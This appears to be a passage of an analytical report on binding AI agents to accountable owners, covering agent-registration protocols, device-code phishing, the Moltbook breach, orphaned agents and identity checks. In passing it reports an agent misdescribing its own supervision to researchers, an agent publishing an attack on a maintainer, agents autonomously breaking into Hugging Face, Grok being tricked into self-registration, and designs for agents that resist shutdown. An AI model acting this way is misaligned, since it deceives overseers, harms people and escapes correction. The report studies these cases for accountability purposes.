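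Such an agent may still be traceable. In Hardt's sketches for web and mobile apps, the user logs in to the agent provider before the agent gets its key, so the provider has an account on record. But Hardt also describes a minimal provider that keeps no user accounts. People who run their own agents can act as their own provider by publishing a key on a web domain they control, and an investigator might trace them through the domain. The September draft is inconsistent about whether this is allowed. It lists self-hosted agents that issue their own tokens as a common arrangement, but in explaining the design, Hardt writes that every agent must have a token from a separate provider.

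It can also be hard for a service to connect an agent's early activity with the person identified later. At first the service may have the agent's identifier. Once the agent presents a person token, the service receives only an identifier for the person, because Hardt wants to prevent services from discriminating between agent products. The agent token and the person token both refer to the agent's signing key, so a service can link the two if the key is the same. But Hardt recommends that most agents generate a new signing key with each new agent token, typically every hour. Once the key changes, the service may be unable to make the link itself.

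The person server sees every authorisation request from its user's agents. This is useful for investigations but also makes the server an attractive target for attackers. Hardt lists four known implementations of AAuth and calls them all exploratory, so there is little practical experience with the binding.

### The designs compared

| Design | What the agent can do before a claim | How long it may stay unclaimed | Who holds the key afterwards | Whether its earlier record stays attached |
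|---|---|---|---|---|
| auth.md, anonymous start | Whatever the service allows (read-only in WorkOS's example) | The service decides | The agent, with new tokens | Yes, under the same registration number |
| auth.md, email first | Nothing | The service decides, but each code lasts ten minutes at most | The agent, which gets its first token at the claim | There is only the sign-up request |
| Cloudflare temporary account | Run a public site with databases and task queues | 60 minutes, then Cloudflare deletes the account | The user controls the account; the launch post doesn't cover the agent's old token | The site and its data come with the account |
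| SAL | Restricted actions | Emmerich gives no limit | The agent, with the same key | Yes, under the same key |
| AAuth | Whatever a service allows on the agent's identity alone | No limit | The agent | At the provider, yes; at a service, only if it can match the signing key |

In auth.md, SAL and AAuth, the person who claims an agent becomes responsible for it and gains some power to cut off its access, while the agent keeps a working credential. A person who claims an agent without knowing what it has done may therefore become responsible for its past actions as well as its future ones. SAL and auth.md best preserve the history of those past actions, which helps investigators but gives the claimant more reason to check that history before accepting.

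### Why designers let the agent go first

Designers give several reasons for letting an agent register before anyone claims it. Chatterjee and colleagues emphasise that coding agents work by trial and error. An agent writes something, publishes it and checks the result, so it needs cheap, disposable places to publish. They add that companies with agent platforms are already building ways to publish without extra credentials, and that people are starting to expect this.

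WorkOS emphasises that a service can accept agents from tools that can't vouch for a user, without maintaining a list of trusted providers. When the user later claims the agent, they go through the service's normal sign-in page, so checks such as multi-factor authentication still apply.

*Agent Handoff Protocol (AHP) Specification* (2026) proposes temporary workspaces in which an agent builds something and a human evaluates it before claiming it. This order helps the user, who can inspect the work before becoming responsible for it. If the user has to log in first, they are already the account holder when the agent makes mistakes.

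Only some of these reasons justify giving an agent power before a person claims it. Hardt's point that agents discover services as they work, and WorkOS's point about reach, are reasons to let the agent start the sign-up, which the email-first version of auth.md also allows. A credential that works without a person is necessary only when the agent can't wait for a person, or when the user wants to see results before deciding.

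Even a background agent usually has a user who started it. That user could have logged in to the service beforehand, or the agent provider could vouch for them while they're away. That leaves the agent that needs an unexpected service, has no provider to vouch for it, and can't reach its user. This will happen, but the agent probably won't need a public website. A private test site that only the agent and its user could open would let the agent publish and check in the same way, and would be of little use to someone running a fake shop.

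The drawbacks that WorkOS lists mostly affect the service. Its engineers have to track unclaimed registrations, expiry times, codes and permission changes, and build a page for claims. Credentials also exist before anyone is responsible for them, and a stolen one could gain permissions when the user claims the agent. The list leaves out people outside the service who might be harmed by an agent that nobody claims.

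WorkOS recommends limits on anonymous registration, since any program on the internet can request it. It suggests defaults of five registrations an hour from one network address and 100 an hour in total, compared with 60 and 1,000 for agents that a provider vouches for. These limits would slow down a single careless script. But an attacker with 20 addresses could use up the whole hourly allowance and lock out every other anonymous agent, and a service at its limit would still accept 2,400 unidentified agents a day. WorkOS also advises services to let requests through if the system that counts them fails, to avoid blocking legitimate agents. During such a failure, the recommended setup would not limit how many agents could register without an owner.

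## How each order can bind an agent to the wrong person

Either order can produce a record that names the wrong owner, which is harder to notice than a missing owner because the record looks correct. When an agent registers itself, the errors arise around the claim. When a person or an agent provider goes first, the errors come from false statements about who the user is, or from theft of a credential that was correct when the service issued it.

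A human posing as an agent is a separate problem. If an owner types messages by hand and sends them with the agent's credential, readers may wrongly think that software wrote them, but the binding still leads to the right person.

### An agent names someone who never agreed

An agent that must name its owner when it signs up, as at Inkbox, may name the wrong person. In auth.md, the service gives the confirmation code to the agent and never emails it, so the person named may not hear about the request.

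WorkOS recommends logging both the request for a claim and the confirmation, but only the confirmation is evidence that anyone agreed. An investigator who searches the logs for an email address could find the request and mistake it for a binding.

Ordinary websites have had a similar weakness. Sudhodanan and Paverd (2022), in *Pre-hijacked accounts*, studied what happens when an attacker creates an account in a victim's name before the victim signs up. The attacker needs little more than the victim's email address. In one version, the attacker registers with that address and stays logged in. When the victim later tries to join, they see a message that the account already exists. The victim assumes they have forgotten signing up, resets the password and starts using the account. If the reset doesn't end old sessions, the attacker can still use the account too.

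The researchers started from the 150 most popular websites in the Alexa ranking and tested 75 of them by hand between January and June 2021. They skipped the rest for reasons such as language barriers and near-duplicate sites. In 252 tests covering five kinds of attack, they found 56 vulnerabilities, and at least 35 of the 75 services had one or more. The old-session attack was the most common and worked on 19 of the 74 services where they could try it. The researchers reported the flaws to the companies, and some fixed them, so the share of vulnerable services is probably lower now.

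This study examined web accounts before agent registration existed, so we can't infer from it how many agent services have the same flaws. But the cause it identifies is still relevant. The vulnerable services let someone use an account before checking that they owned the email address or phone number attached to it. Many sent a verification email but didn't wait for a reply.

An anonymous start in auth.md also allows use before verification, but by design. It is safer than the websites' practice in one respect, because the registration isn't tied to anyone until someone requests a claim. The danger is that a service may then attach an unconfirmed name to an agent that is already working. Sudhodanan and Paverd mainly recommend that websites verify the address before allowing any further action on the account. The email-first version of auth.md does this for agents.

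### A person approves a stranger's agent

Sometimes an attacker tricks the person named into confirming the agent without realizing it. The attacker starts a claim for their own agent and sends the victim the link and code under a pretext, such as sharing a document. The victim signs in on the service's real page, types the code and becomes the recorded owner. The email check in auth.md doesn't prevent this, because the attacker supplies the victim's address.

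*OAuth 2.0 Device Authorization Grant* (RFC 8628; Denniss, Bradley and colleagues, 2019), the device sign-in standard that WorkOS adapted, warns of this attack and calls it remote phishing. The standard lets one device request access and another approve it, with no technical check that the same person is using both. A viewer setting up a television can see the code on its screen, but someone who gets a code by email has to trust the sender about where it came from.

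The standard recommends that the service tell users they are authorising a device, ask them to confirm that they have it with them, and show information about it. It also recommends short-lived codes, though it notes that an attacker in live contact with the victim can supply a new one.

Attackers have since automated this. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes attacks on governments, charities and companies that seem to have begun in August 2024. Microsoft found no flaw in its code that enabled them. In April 2026, Microsoft described a larger campaign in which the attackers' web page requested a code only when the victim clicked the link, so the code's 15-minute lifetime began when the victim was ready to type it. A second login factor didn't help, since the victims completed that step themselves. In *Making unphishable 2FA phishable*, mjg59 explains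 that even a login method that blocks logins on fake sites fails here, because the site is genuine.

Criminals could rent the tools for this from EvilTokens, a service that cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month, according to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). Microsoft counted more than 12,000 inboxes hit at 10,000 organisations, according to *EvilTokens Attack Hits 12,000 Microsoft 365 Inboxes* (Ticong, 2026). Microsoft took the service offline in September 2026 with a court's authorisation, and police in London arrested two men.

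Attackers continued to use the technique after the takedown. ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Huntress tracked in November. The attackers used their victims' approval to register 468 devices of their own to 326 accounts. Resetting a victim's password didn't remove the attackers' access, so the victim's organisation had to delete the device.

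These attackers wanted access to email and files, and none of their campaigns involved claiming an agent. But the campaigns show that many people will type a code into a genuine page for a request they didn't start. An attacker who tricked someone into claiming an agent this way would gain whatever permissions come with the claim and put an innocent person's name on the record.

Newer guidance from the Internet Engineering Task Force is stricter. *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* (Kasselman, Fett and Skokan) requires anyone who builds such a procedure to assess the risk first, and advises against using it if the risk stays too high. It also recommends checking, where possible, that the two devices are close together. This proximity check is of little use for an agent in a data centre, because a legitimate agent is also far from its user.

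A claim page could instead show when the agent registered and what it has done, and ask whether the user recognises this activity. The attacker can choose the agent's name, so the agent's history is probably better evidence. Microsoft advises organisations to block sign-in by device code wherever they don't need it. A service could likewise omit claims by code if all its users have agent providers that can vouch for them.

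Letting the user go first doesn't remove phishing either. Kasselman and colleagues also cover procedures in which a user signs in, gets a code and enters it on a second device, and warn that attackers persuade users to send them the code. Someone who creates a code for their own agent could be persuaded to give it to a stranger's agent. But they know they started the process, so they have a better chance of noticing that something is wrong.

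### A thief claims the agent

An attacker may also want to become the owner. With Cloudflare's temporary accounts, a stolen link is enough. In auth.md, the email check stops a thief who has only the six-digit code, but not one who has the claim token, because that thief can enter their own email address, sign in and confirm.

The record then lists the thief, probably under a throwaway account, and may omit the user who instructed the agent. If the agent has already caused harm, that user might welcome the mistake.

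A thief could also try to guess a code. Denniss and colleagues give the example of an eight-letter code drawn from 20 letters, which has about 25.6 billion combinations, so five guesses have about a one in five billion chance of success. WorkOS's six-digit code has a million combinations, which raises the chance to one in 200,000, so WorkOS tells services to limit wrong guesses tightly. Even with the right code, a thief using auth.md would also need the secret part of the link and an account with the matching email address.

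WorkOS has each service store only a hash of the claim token, a scrambled version that can't practically be turned back into the original, so someone who copies the service's database gets no usable tokens. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has exposed claim tokens, so the danger is realistic. Hashing doesn't help if a thief takes the token from the agent, which has to keep the original and might print it in a log or a chat. SAL handles this better because it requires the agent's signature as well as the person's, so a thief would need the agent's private key.

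### Credentials that survive the claim

A claim can name the right person and still leave someone else with access. In auth.md, if a thief copies an access token before the claim, the claim gives that token wider permissions unless the service cancels the token. The log then records the thief's actions under the new owner's registration.

The claim token also needs protection, because the agent presents it after the claim to collect its new credentials, and anyone with a copy could do the same. A service could guard against this by accepting the token only once after the claim and raising an alarm if someone presents it again.

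The old-session attack on websites exploited the same mistake. When LinkedIn users changed their password, a box let them end their other sessions, but it was unticked by default. After the researchers reported this, LinkedIn made ending those sessions the default. WorkOS's security notes make replacing old tokens optional, which is the approach LinkedIn abandoned. Sudhodanan and Paverd recommend that a password reset cancel every other session and token, and a claim should do the same.

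SAL can't adopt this remedy as easily because the agent keeps one key for life. A thief who copied the key before the claim can still sign as the agent afterwards, and replacing the key would cut the agent off from its history.

### False statements from agent providers

When an agent provider vouches for a user, the service relies on the provider to identify the right person, but a careless or dishonest provider could name the wrong one. Sudhodanan and Paverd tested this with login companies. Zoom let customers connect a login company of their choice, and the researchers used one that didn't verify the email addresses of test accounts to create a Zoom account in a victim's name. When the victim signed up, Zoom put them into that account without warning. Zoom rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it.

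The defence in auth.md is first-link confirmation. When a provider's statement matches an existing account only by email address or phone number, the user must sign in and confirm the link. The user's signed-in session authorises the link, so a false statement from the provider is not enough to take over the account. The confirmation page also takes the provider's name from the service's own list, which prevents a dishonest provider from passing itself off as another.

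This rule protects people who already have an account. If the service finds no match, WorkOS allows it to create an account from the provider's statement alone. If that statement is false, the service creates an account in the name of someone who may never have visited it, as in the pre-hijacking study. Sudhodanan and Paverd say the service should either get a strong guarantee that the provider checked the address or check it again itself. An attacker could also phish the first-link confirmation, because it uses the same kind of code as a claim.

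A compromised provider is more dangerous. Once a user has confirmed the first link, the service accepts later statements about them without asking again. An attacker who controls the provider's signing key can impersonate every user already linked through that provider. Requiring a login within the past hour doesn't help, because the login time comes from the provider's statement. WorkOS recommends auditing every change to the list of trusted providers and having a way to cancel all of a customer's agent credentials at once. Both measures limit the damage only after the service learns of the compromise.

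### Stolen delegated tokens

A thief can also steal a token that a user correctly delegated to an agent. The record, which was accurate until the theft, then lists the thief's actions under the user's name.

Short token lifetimes help. The access tokens in WorkOS's example last an hour, and WorkOS tells services never to issue refresh tokens, which would let a thief keep fetching new access tokens. But Microsoft found that cancelling a phished user's sessions often left existing access tokens working for up to an hour, and that the attackers frequently used this time. Microsoft recommends temporarily disabling the whole account, even if this causes some disruption.

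Tying the token to a key is a stronger defence. In AAuth, the agent signs each request, so a copied token is useless without the agent's signing key. A thief who takes over the computer where the agent runs might get both the token and the key.

### How far each failure spreads

| Failure | How far it spreads | Who is likely to find out first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent names someone who never agreed | One registration, though a script can repeat it | The person named, if the service contacts them |
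| A person approves a stranger's agent | One victim per approval, but thousands in an automated campaign | The service or the victim's employer, from unusual sign-ins |
| A thief claims the agent | One account and its contents | The real user, when their own claim fails |
| A copied credential survives the claim | One registration | Perhaps nobody, until the thief does something visible |
| A provider asserts a victim's email address | Any service that accepts it without confirmation | The victim, if the service asks for confirmation |
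| An attacker compromises a provider | Every linked user, at every service that trusts the provider | The provider, or services that notice similar complaints |
| A thief steals a delegated token | Whatever the token allows until it expires | The user, from activity they don't recognise |

Principal-initiated binding has the failure with the widest reach, a compromised provider. This failure may also be the easiest to contain once someone discovers it, because the provider knows its users and the services can all stop trusting the same key. Failures around a claim are smaller, but an attacker can repeat them with little effort, and the victims are scattered across services they may never have used.

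Relying on those victims to find out is unwise. Sudhodanan and Paverd assumed that people ignore emails from services where they have no account, and some of the attacks left no sign that even an attentive victim could see. When they reported one flaw to Instagram, the company replied that users were responsible for checking their profiles for unfamiliar contact details, but someone who doesn't know that they own an agent has no profile to check.

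### Whether a false binding is worse than none

An unclaimed agent leaves investigators without a name, but a falsely bound one may lead them to spend their first days on an innocent person while records that could have led to the attacker expire. If that person was phished, they would struggle to prove their innocence, because they did sign in and type the code, and a guilty owner could also claim to have been phished. A false binding may also make the agent more dangerous. In WorkOS's example, the agent can write data only after someone claims it, so an attacker who tricks a person into claiming it also gains the ability to write data through it.

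But a falsely named person can sometimes help an investigation. They may still have the phishing email, and as the recorded owner they may be able to cut off the agent's access. A user whose token was stolen can say which agent had it and what they had asked that agent to do. If no one has claimed an agent, there may be no witness. Many falsely named people, however, won't find out in time to do any of this.

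A false binding is therefore usually worse than none if the service presents it as confirmed. It does much less harm if the record shows that the name came only from the agent or the provider and is unconfirmed. A service could note beside each name whether the agent supplied it, a provider asserted it, or a signed-in user confirmed it. WorkOS also recommends recording network addresses at registration, when the claim is requested and when it is completed. A mismatch is weak evidence of phishing, since an agent in a data centre and its real owner would also have different addresses.

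Investigators should treat even a confirmed name as a lead and look for contact between the person and the agent that predates the claim. A real owner will usually have given the agent instructions, paid for it or logged in to its provider. Someone tricked into approving it probably had no connection with it before the phishing message arrived.

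## Agents that no one answers for

An agent can have nobody to answer for it because nobody claimed it, its owner left, it kept working after its user stopped paying attention, or its operator is hiding. Whether the principal provisions the agent or the agent registers itself affects which of these is likely.

### How agents end up without an owner

Only agents that register themselves can exist without ever having been claimed, because provisioning by the principal records a name first. An agent may go unclaimed because the user lost interest, or because it was running in the background and the user never saw the claim link.

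An orphaned agent is one that has lost its accountable person but still runs or holds credentials. This can happen whether the principal provisioned the agent or the agent registered itself. In a company, the employee named in the directory may resign. On a public service, the owner may delete the account they used to claim the agent. Giving agents their own identities is otherwise good practice, but it makes orphans more likely. Closing an employee's login cuts off any agent that runs on it, while an agent with its own identity keeps running until somebody remembers to shut it down.

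Other agents outlive the session in which a user authorised them. Their owners can still be found but may no longer know what the agents are doing. This tends to happen when a logged-in user delegates to an agent, because the token is meant to keep working after the user goes offline. Agents can't be relied on to report whether their owners still supervise them. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) had owners pass a set of questions to their agents. One agent replied that it couldn't post replies without its owner's approval. The owner told the researchers that there was no approval step and that the agent posted automatically every three hours.

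An operator who wants to stay hidden can log in with a throwaway email address and then provision the agent, or let the agent register itself and never claim it. Self-registration is easier because the operator doesn't need an account. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) warns that one operator can easily create or take over a fleet of agents and then deny owning them.

When an agent is unclaimed, the service often can't tell from its record whether the user forgot the link or is avoiding it.

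### Moltbook's claim link

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is probably the best-documented example of agents registering themselves in large numbers. Matt Schlicht, an AI entrepreneur, launched it on 28 January 2026. Agents could post, comment and vote, while humans were only supposed to watch.

The site gave new users three steps, which Willison, a British software developer, reproduced on his blog. The user sent their agent the instructions for joining, the agent signed up and sent back a claim link, and the user posted on X to verify ownership. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) gives the wording of such a post as "I'm claiming my AI agent 'AgentName' on @moltbook". Registration took a single request with no authentication, according to *Form Without Function* by Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026).

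The public post shows that whoever made it controls an X account, but not who they are or even that they are human. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly tricked Grok, the chatbot that posts on X, into creating and verifying its own Moltbook account, as Gizmodo's *It Turns Out 'Social Media for AI Agents' Is a Security Nightmare* reports.

Moltbook listed 32,912 agents on 30 January. Within days it listed about 1.5 million, and researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's data. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the public website's code contained a database key. Such keys can be safe to publish if the database restricts what each visitor may see, but Moltbook hadn't set up those restrictions.

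Each agent's record included its API key, its claim token and a verification code. A thief could use the API key to post as the agent, or use the claim token and code to become the recorded owner of an agent that nobody had claimed yet. O'Reilly, who found the flaw independently, told Gizmodo that only a little over 16,000 accounts were verified and that an attacker could have taken any of the other 1.47 million before the rightful owners finished signing up.

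Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00 the next day. Closing the database didn't invalidate the copied keys. O'Reilly pointed out that replacing all the API keys would lock the agents out, and that Schlicht could send them new ones only if he had contact details for their owners. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that Moltbook did reset every agent's token before it restarted on 3 February, so operators had to notice the outage and reconnect their agents. If an agent is unclaimed, the service has no owner to warn when something goes wrong.

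### Testing the 88-to-1 ratio

The most widely repeated figure from the breach is 88 agents per human on Moltbook. Wiz calculated it by dividing the 1.5 million registered agents by the roughly 17,000 owners it found in the database. Wiz concluded that the network largely consisted of humans operating fleets of bots.

The division is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Moltbook had no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, so a short script could create any number of them. Gal Nagli of Wiz says he directed his own agent to register a million (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). If the 1.5 million included all of those, removing them would leave about 500,000 agents and a ratio of 29 to 1.

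Even the lower ratio of 88 agents per owner is misleading, because it divides all the agents among people who had mostly claimed one each. The number of owners nearly matches the number of verified accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues later found the same pattern in a much larger group. Of the 106,916 X accounts they had linked to agents by 9 March, only eight were linked to more than one. Only about 1% of the registered agents had a confirmed owner.

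The verified share has since grown. In early June 2026, Moltbook's site listed about 2.9 million registered agents, and a human had verified about 207,000 of them (7%). But the number without a confirmed owner had also grown, to about 2.7 million.

Most of these agents did nothing on the site, so this was probably less serious than it sounds. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* found that only 20,894 agents had posted anything by 2 February. Nearly all the agents that posted had an owner on record. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) collected posts from 46,872 agents in the first 12 days, and all of their profiles contained owner data. Lai and colleagues found an owner's X handle for 97% of about 182,000 agents, using data that run to mid-June.

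Claiming therefore seems to have been almost a requirement for taking part on Moltbook. An agent that was never claimed there was usually just a database record, and the main danger was that a thief might claim it. An unclaimed agent on Cloudflare can publish a website immediately, so a much smaller number of them could do more harm.

### Who ran the accounts

A person can open several X accounts and claim one agent with each. Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the one-to-one pattern as evidence that Moltbook had no bot farms and that each of the 106,916 X accounts belonged to a separate human. Many of the accounts look as if they were opened just to claim an agent. In the same data, 71.1% had a default picture and no biography, and the median account had no followers.

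Li found more direct signs of shared control. Some agents had names with consecutive numbers, such as MoltBot_1 and MoltBot_2, which suggests that one operator registered them as a batch. Four other accounts wrote about 131,000 comments, 32% of those in Li's initial data, and posted almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, but also reports that their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which could mean several operators. If one person did control them, Moltbook's records could still have shown four unrelated owners.

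Li collected 447,043 comments, and 39% of them had a blank author field, which left no account to investigate. Li suggests that either the platform had posted these comments automatically or somebody was trying to conceal where they came from.

Li also tried to work out which agents were acting on a schedule and which had a human prompting them. Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that activates an agent at regular intervals, so an agent that no one prompts should post at a fairly steady pace. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A perfectly regular agent scores zero. Of 9,838 agents, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The method is rough, since an agent would also post irregularly if it ran on a laptop that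 its owner often closed.

Still, many of these agents probably had someone actively directing them. Even an agent that runs on a schedule follows instructions somebody wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the configuration files in which people set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and notes that some files leave the agent much more freedom than others. When no one answers for a Moltbook agent, it is usually because the records don't lead to the person behind it.

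Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026. In an internal post quoted in TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, a Meta vice-president described it as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". A claimed agent was linked to an X handle, and a victim who looked up that handle would often have found an empty profile.

### When the owner leaves

Lai and colleagues wanted to interview the people behind Moltbook agents, so they had to look for the owners, as an injured party would. On 10 August 2026, about six months after Moltbook's launch, they looked up the X handles on record for 1,494 agents that had been active for at least four weeks. They found that 213 of the handles (14%) no longer led to a live account, because X had suspended it or the owner had renamed or deleted it.

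Renaming an account causes a different problem from deleting one. The owner may still be running the agent, but the record points to a handle they no longer use. If someone else takes that handle, the record points to the wrong person.

The owners of live accounts were not much easier to reach. X doesn't show users' email addresses, so the researchers searched biographies and personal websites and found a usable address for 58 of the 1,494 agents. They could have reached another 1,180 owners only by direct message on X, and had no way to reach the remaining 256. A service that held a private email address for each owner would reach more of them, but an outsider with a complaint would depend on that service to pass on a message.

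These agents had a steady record of activity, and their owners had probably taken more interest in them than most owners do. Among all agents, abandonment seems to be normal. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 96.5% of agents had stopped posting more than two days before the end of their 40-day study. Some owners had presumably switched their agents off. Others may have left theirs running with a valid key, and Moltbook couldn't distinguish the two cases from the lack of posts.

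This decay is easier to stop inside a company, because the employer knows when someone leaves. But the personnel system still has to notify the agent directory, and someone has to act on the notice. Recording a name when the agent starts work doesn't ensure that either happens.

### Tracing an agent after it has caused harm

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting library Matplotlib, after he rejected code it had submitted. Shambaugh later wrote on his blog that someone had come forward anonymously as the operator. The post could be attributed to a specific agent, but Shambaugh learned only what the operator chose to tell him and still had no name to put in a legal complaint.

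The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ended differently. Hadfield and colleagues report that it was eventually traced to OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack autonomously. OpenAI is a company with a legal address, so Hugging Face then had an identifiable party to pursue.

Hadfield and colleagues doubt that future cases will be as easy. A malicious operator could cover their tracks, which OpenAI had much less opportunity to do. They also consider an AI that has no human principal and runs itself on poorly monitored infrastructure. In that case, even a perfect investigation might lead only to a rented server and a payment from the agent's own wallet.

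### Expiry, leases, suspension and transfer

A service or an employer can deal with an ownerless agent by letting its credentials expire, requiring someone to renew them, suspending the agent, or assigning it to a new owner.

Automatic expiry ends a credential at a fixed time, even if nobody notices that the agent's owner is missing. This suits agents that nobody has claimed, as with Cloudflare's 60-minute limit, but it suits long-running agents less well. If a company relies on an agent to process invoices, a short limit would keep interrupting the work, while a long one would leave an orphaned agent with access for months.

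A renewable lease also runs out, but the accountable person can extend it. If an owner leaves at a random point in a 30-day lease, the credential keeps working for 15 days on average and 30 at most. Shorter leases reduce this period but require more renewals. At the rough estimate of 14 agents per employee given earlier, each employee would have to renew about one lease every two days if leases were monthly, and two a day if they were weekly. People who get that many requests may start approving them by reflex, as South expects them to do with authorisation requests.

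A lease reveals a missing owner only if a person has to renew it. AAuth limits agent tokens to 24 hours, but the agent can fetch the next token from its provider by itself and could keep doing so long after its owner had died.

Moltbook's resets came closer to a real renewal. After the February breach, operators had to reconnect their agents. In March, a user on X reported that Meta had cancelled every API key again and that an agent needed human verification to get a new one. A reset like this removes agents whose owners have left for good, along with those whose owners are only on holiday.

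Suspension blocks an agent's credentials but keeps its account, logs and ownership record. It is probably the best first step when an owner disappears and nobody knows what depends on the agent, because it can be reversed and preserves evidence that deletion might destroy. The service can also restrict the agent without suspending it. When Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, the average number of actions they took on their first day fell from about 33 to 4, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. Moltbook's instruction files advised agents to do things such as upvote good posts, but this advice had little effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist that agents ran. A service that wants to restrict ownerless agents should therefore enforce the limits itself rather than rely on written advice.

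Forced transfer gives an orphaned agent a new accountable person. An employer can do this because it can tell a manager to take over. The record should keep both names, with dates, so that investigators can see who was in charge when something happened. The new owner may be accountable only in name, because a manager who inherits 40 agents in an afternoon won't understand what most of them do.

A public service can't order a stranger to take responsibility for an agent. It could let volunteers take over, but an agent's history is valuable, and a volunteer could use the agent's reputation to promote a scam. One record that Wiz published belonged to an agent with more than 500,000 reputation points.

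| Remedy | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | Agents that nobody has claimed | Interrupts useful agents, or leaves orphans running if the limit is long |
| Renewable lease | Agents that outlive a session, and owners who leave quietly | People approve by reflex, or the agent renews by itself |
| Suspension | Orphaned agents whose work nobody fully understands | Can stop something that others depend on |
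| Forced transfer | Orphaned agents inside an organisation | Produces nominal owners |

A company could suspend an agent on the day its owner leaves, give the owner's manager two weeks to review it and take it over, and revoke its credentials if the manager declines. If an agent can't safely stop, the manager would have to take it over before the owner's last day.

None of the four does much about an operator who is trying to hide. The operator can let an agent expire and register another, or renew a lease under a false name as easily as they started it.

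### Agents on their operators' own machines

All these remedies act on an account or a credential, while the agent itself may be running somewhere else.

Huamani describes OpenClaw agents as running on their users' own hardware, where they can read and manage files and connect to messaging apps. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that the program stays active in the background and works through a checklist every 30 minutes by default. If Moltbook cancelled such an agent's key, the agent would lose access to Moltbook but keep its files, its messaging accounts and any other credentials, and it could register again with a single request.

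Whoever controls the computer an agent runs on can switch the agent off. If the operator rents a server, the hosting company can switch it off too. If the agent relies on a model that an AI company runs, that company can cut off its access. But an agent that uses a downloaded model on its operator's own computer depends on neither company, and if the operator is unknown, nobody else can stop it.

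Some developers want agents to be even harder to shut down. OpenAgents, a software project, is designing what it calls sovereign agents, each with its own cryptographic identity and Bitcoin wallet. The design splits control of the keys so that no single operator can extract them. A human still deploys and configures each agent, but others would identify the agent by its key, which wouldn't necessarily reveal who that person is.

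OpenAgents hasn't finished connecting the parts of this system, so it isn't yet evidence of how such agents behave. If it works as described, an agent that ran out of money would go dormant with its identity and memory intact, and could start again when it received funds. The money wouldn't have to come from the person who deployed it, so a stranger could revive an agent whose operator had left years before.

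## Identity checks on the person behind the agent

A binding can trace an agent only to what the service knows about the person behind it. Moltbook asked for a public post on X, so even a perfectly secure binding there would have led only to an X handle.

### What different kinds of evidence prove

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) defines three levels of assurance for identity checks. At the first level, the service checks the details an applicant gives against a credible source to confirm that such a person exists. At the second, it asks for more evidence and does more to confirm that the evidence is genuine and belongs to the applicant. At the third, a trained employee meets the applicant on site and the service records a biometric, such as a fingerprint. A handle or an email address normally falls below the first level because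 it shows only that somebody controls an account.

A passport can support a weak check or a strong one. Someone who types in a passport number proves only that they know the number. If a phone reads the passport's chip, the service can confirm that a government issued the document. If the service also compares the holder's face with the photo on the chip, it can confirm that the right person is holding the passport.

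The table compares five common kinds of evidence from the point of view of a stranger whom the agent has harmed.

| Evidence | Identify | Reach | Stop | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media handle | No | By public or direct message, while the account exists | No | None, unless the platform reveals more |
| Email address | No | Privately, while someone reads the mailbox | No | None, unless the email company reveals more |
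| Payment card | Through the bank that issued it | Through the bank | The bank can block further payments | Buyers can dispute a charge; others may need a court order for the name |
| Passport | Yes, if the service checks the holder | Poorly, since it usually has no verified address | No | A person to sue, once someone finds them |
| Company record | The company, but perhaps not the people behind it | At its registered address | The directors can order it | A company to sue, which may have no money |

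The best identity check depends on its purpose. A passport is the best evidence of a person's name, followed by a card, but a company record is better for delivering a complaint. An injured party would do best with both a checked passport and a current address. Someone has to keep the address up to date, or it will stop working, as many Moltbook owners' handles did.

None of this evidence helps with attribution, which depends on whether each agent has its own credential.

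### What banks check, and what an agent lacks

Know your customer (KYC) duties, which come mainly from laws against money laundering, are the most developed system for finding out who is behind an account. A US bank has five main duties:

1. Identification. The bank collects the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number.
2. Verification. It checks these details against documents or independent records.
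3. Beneficial ownership. When a company first opens an account, the bank identifies anyone who owns 25% or more of it and one person who controls it.
4. Monitoring. The bank watches for transactions that don't fit the customer and reports suspicious ones to the authorities.
5. Record-keeping. It keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

Know your agent (KYA) checks borrow from this list. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov (2025), a consultant, proposes that banks establish an agent's origin and owner, assess its risks before giving it access, and then monitor it. Gorelov also argues that US rules against money laundering and sanctions evasion might require banks to link every agent to a verified customer. If so, KYA would add to the check on the person rather than replace it.

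| Bank's duty | Nearest equivalent for an agent | What has no equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Record the agent's identifier, provider and principal | A date of birth or a home address |
| Verification | Check the agent's signature and the code it is running | A body to compare with the record |
| Beneficial ownership | Trace the agent's authority back to a human or company | Shareholdings that show who has control |
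| Monitoring | Compare its actions with its permissions | A long record of normal human habits |
| Record-keeping | Keep authorisations, instructions and logs | A single account closure that ends the relationship, since copies may keep running |

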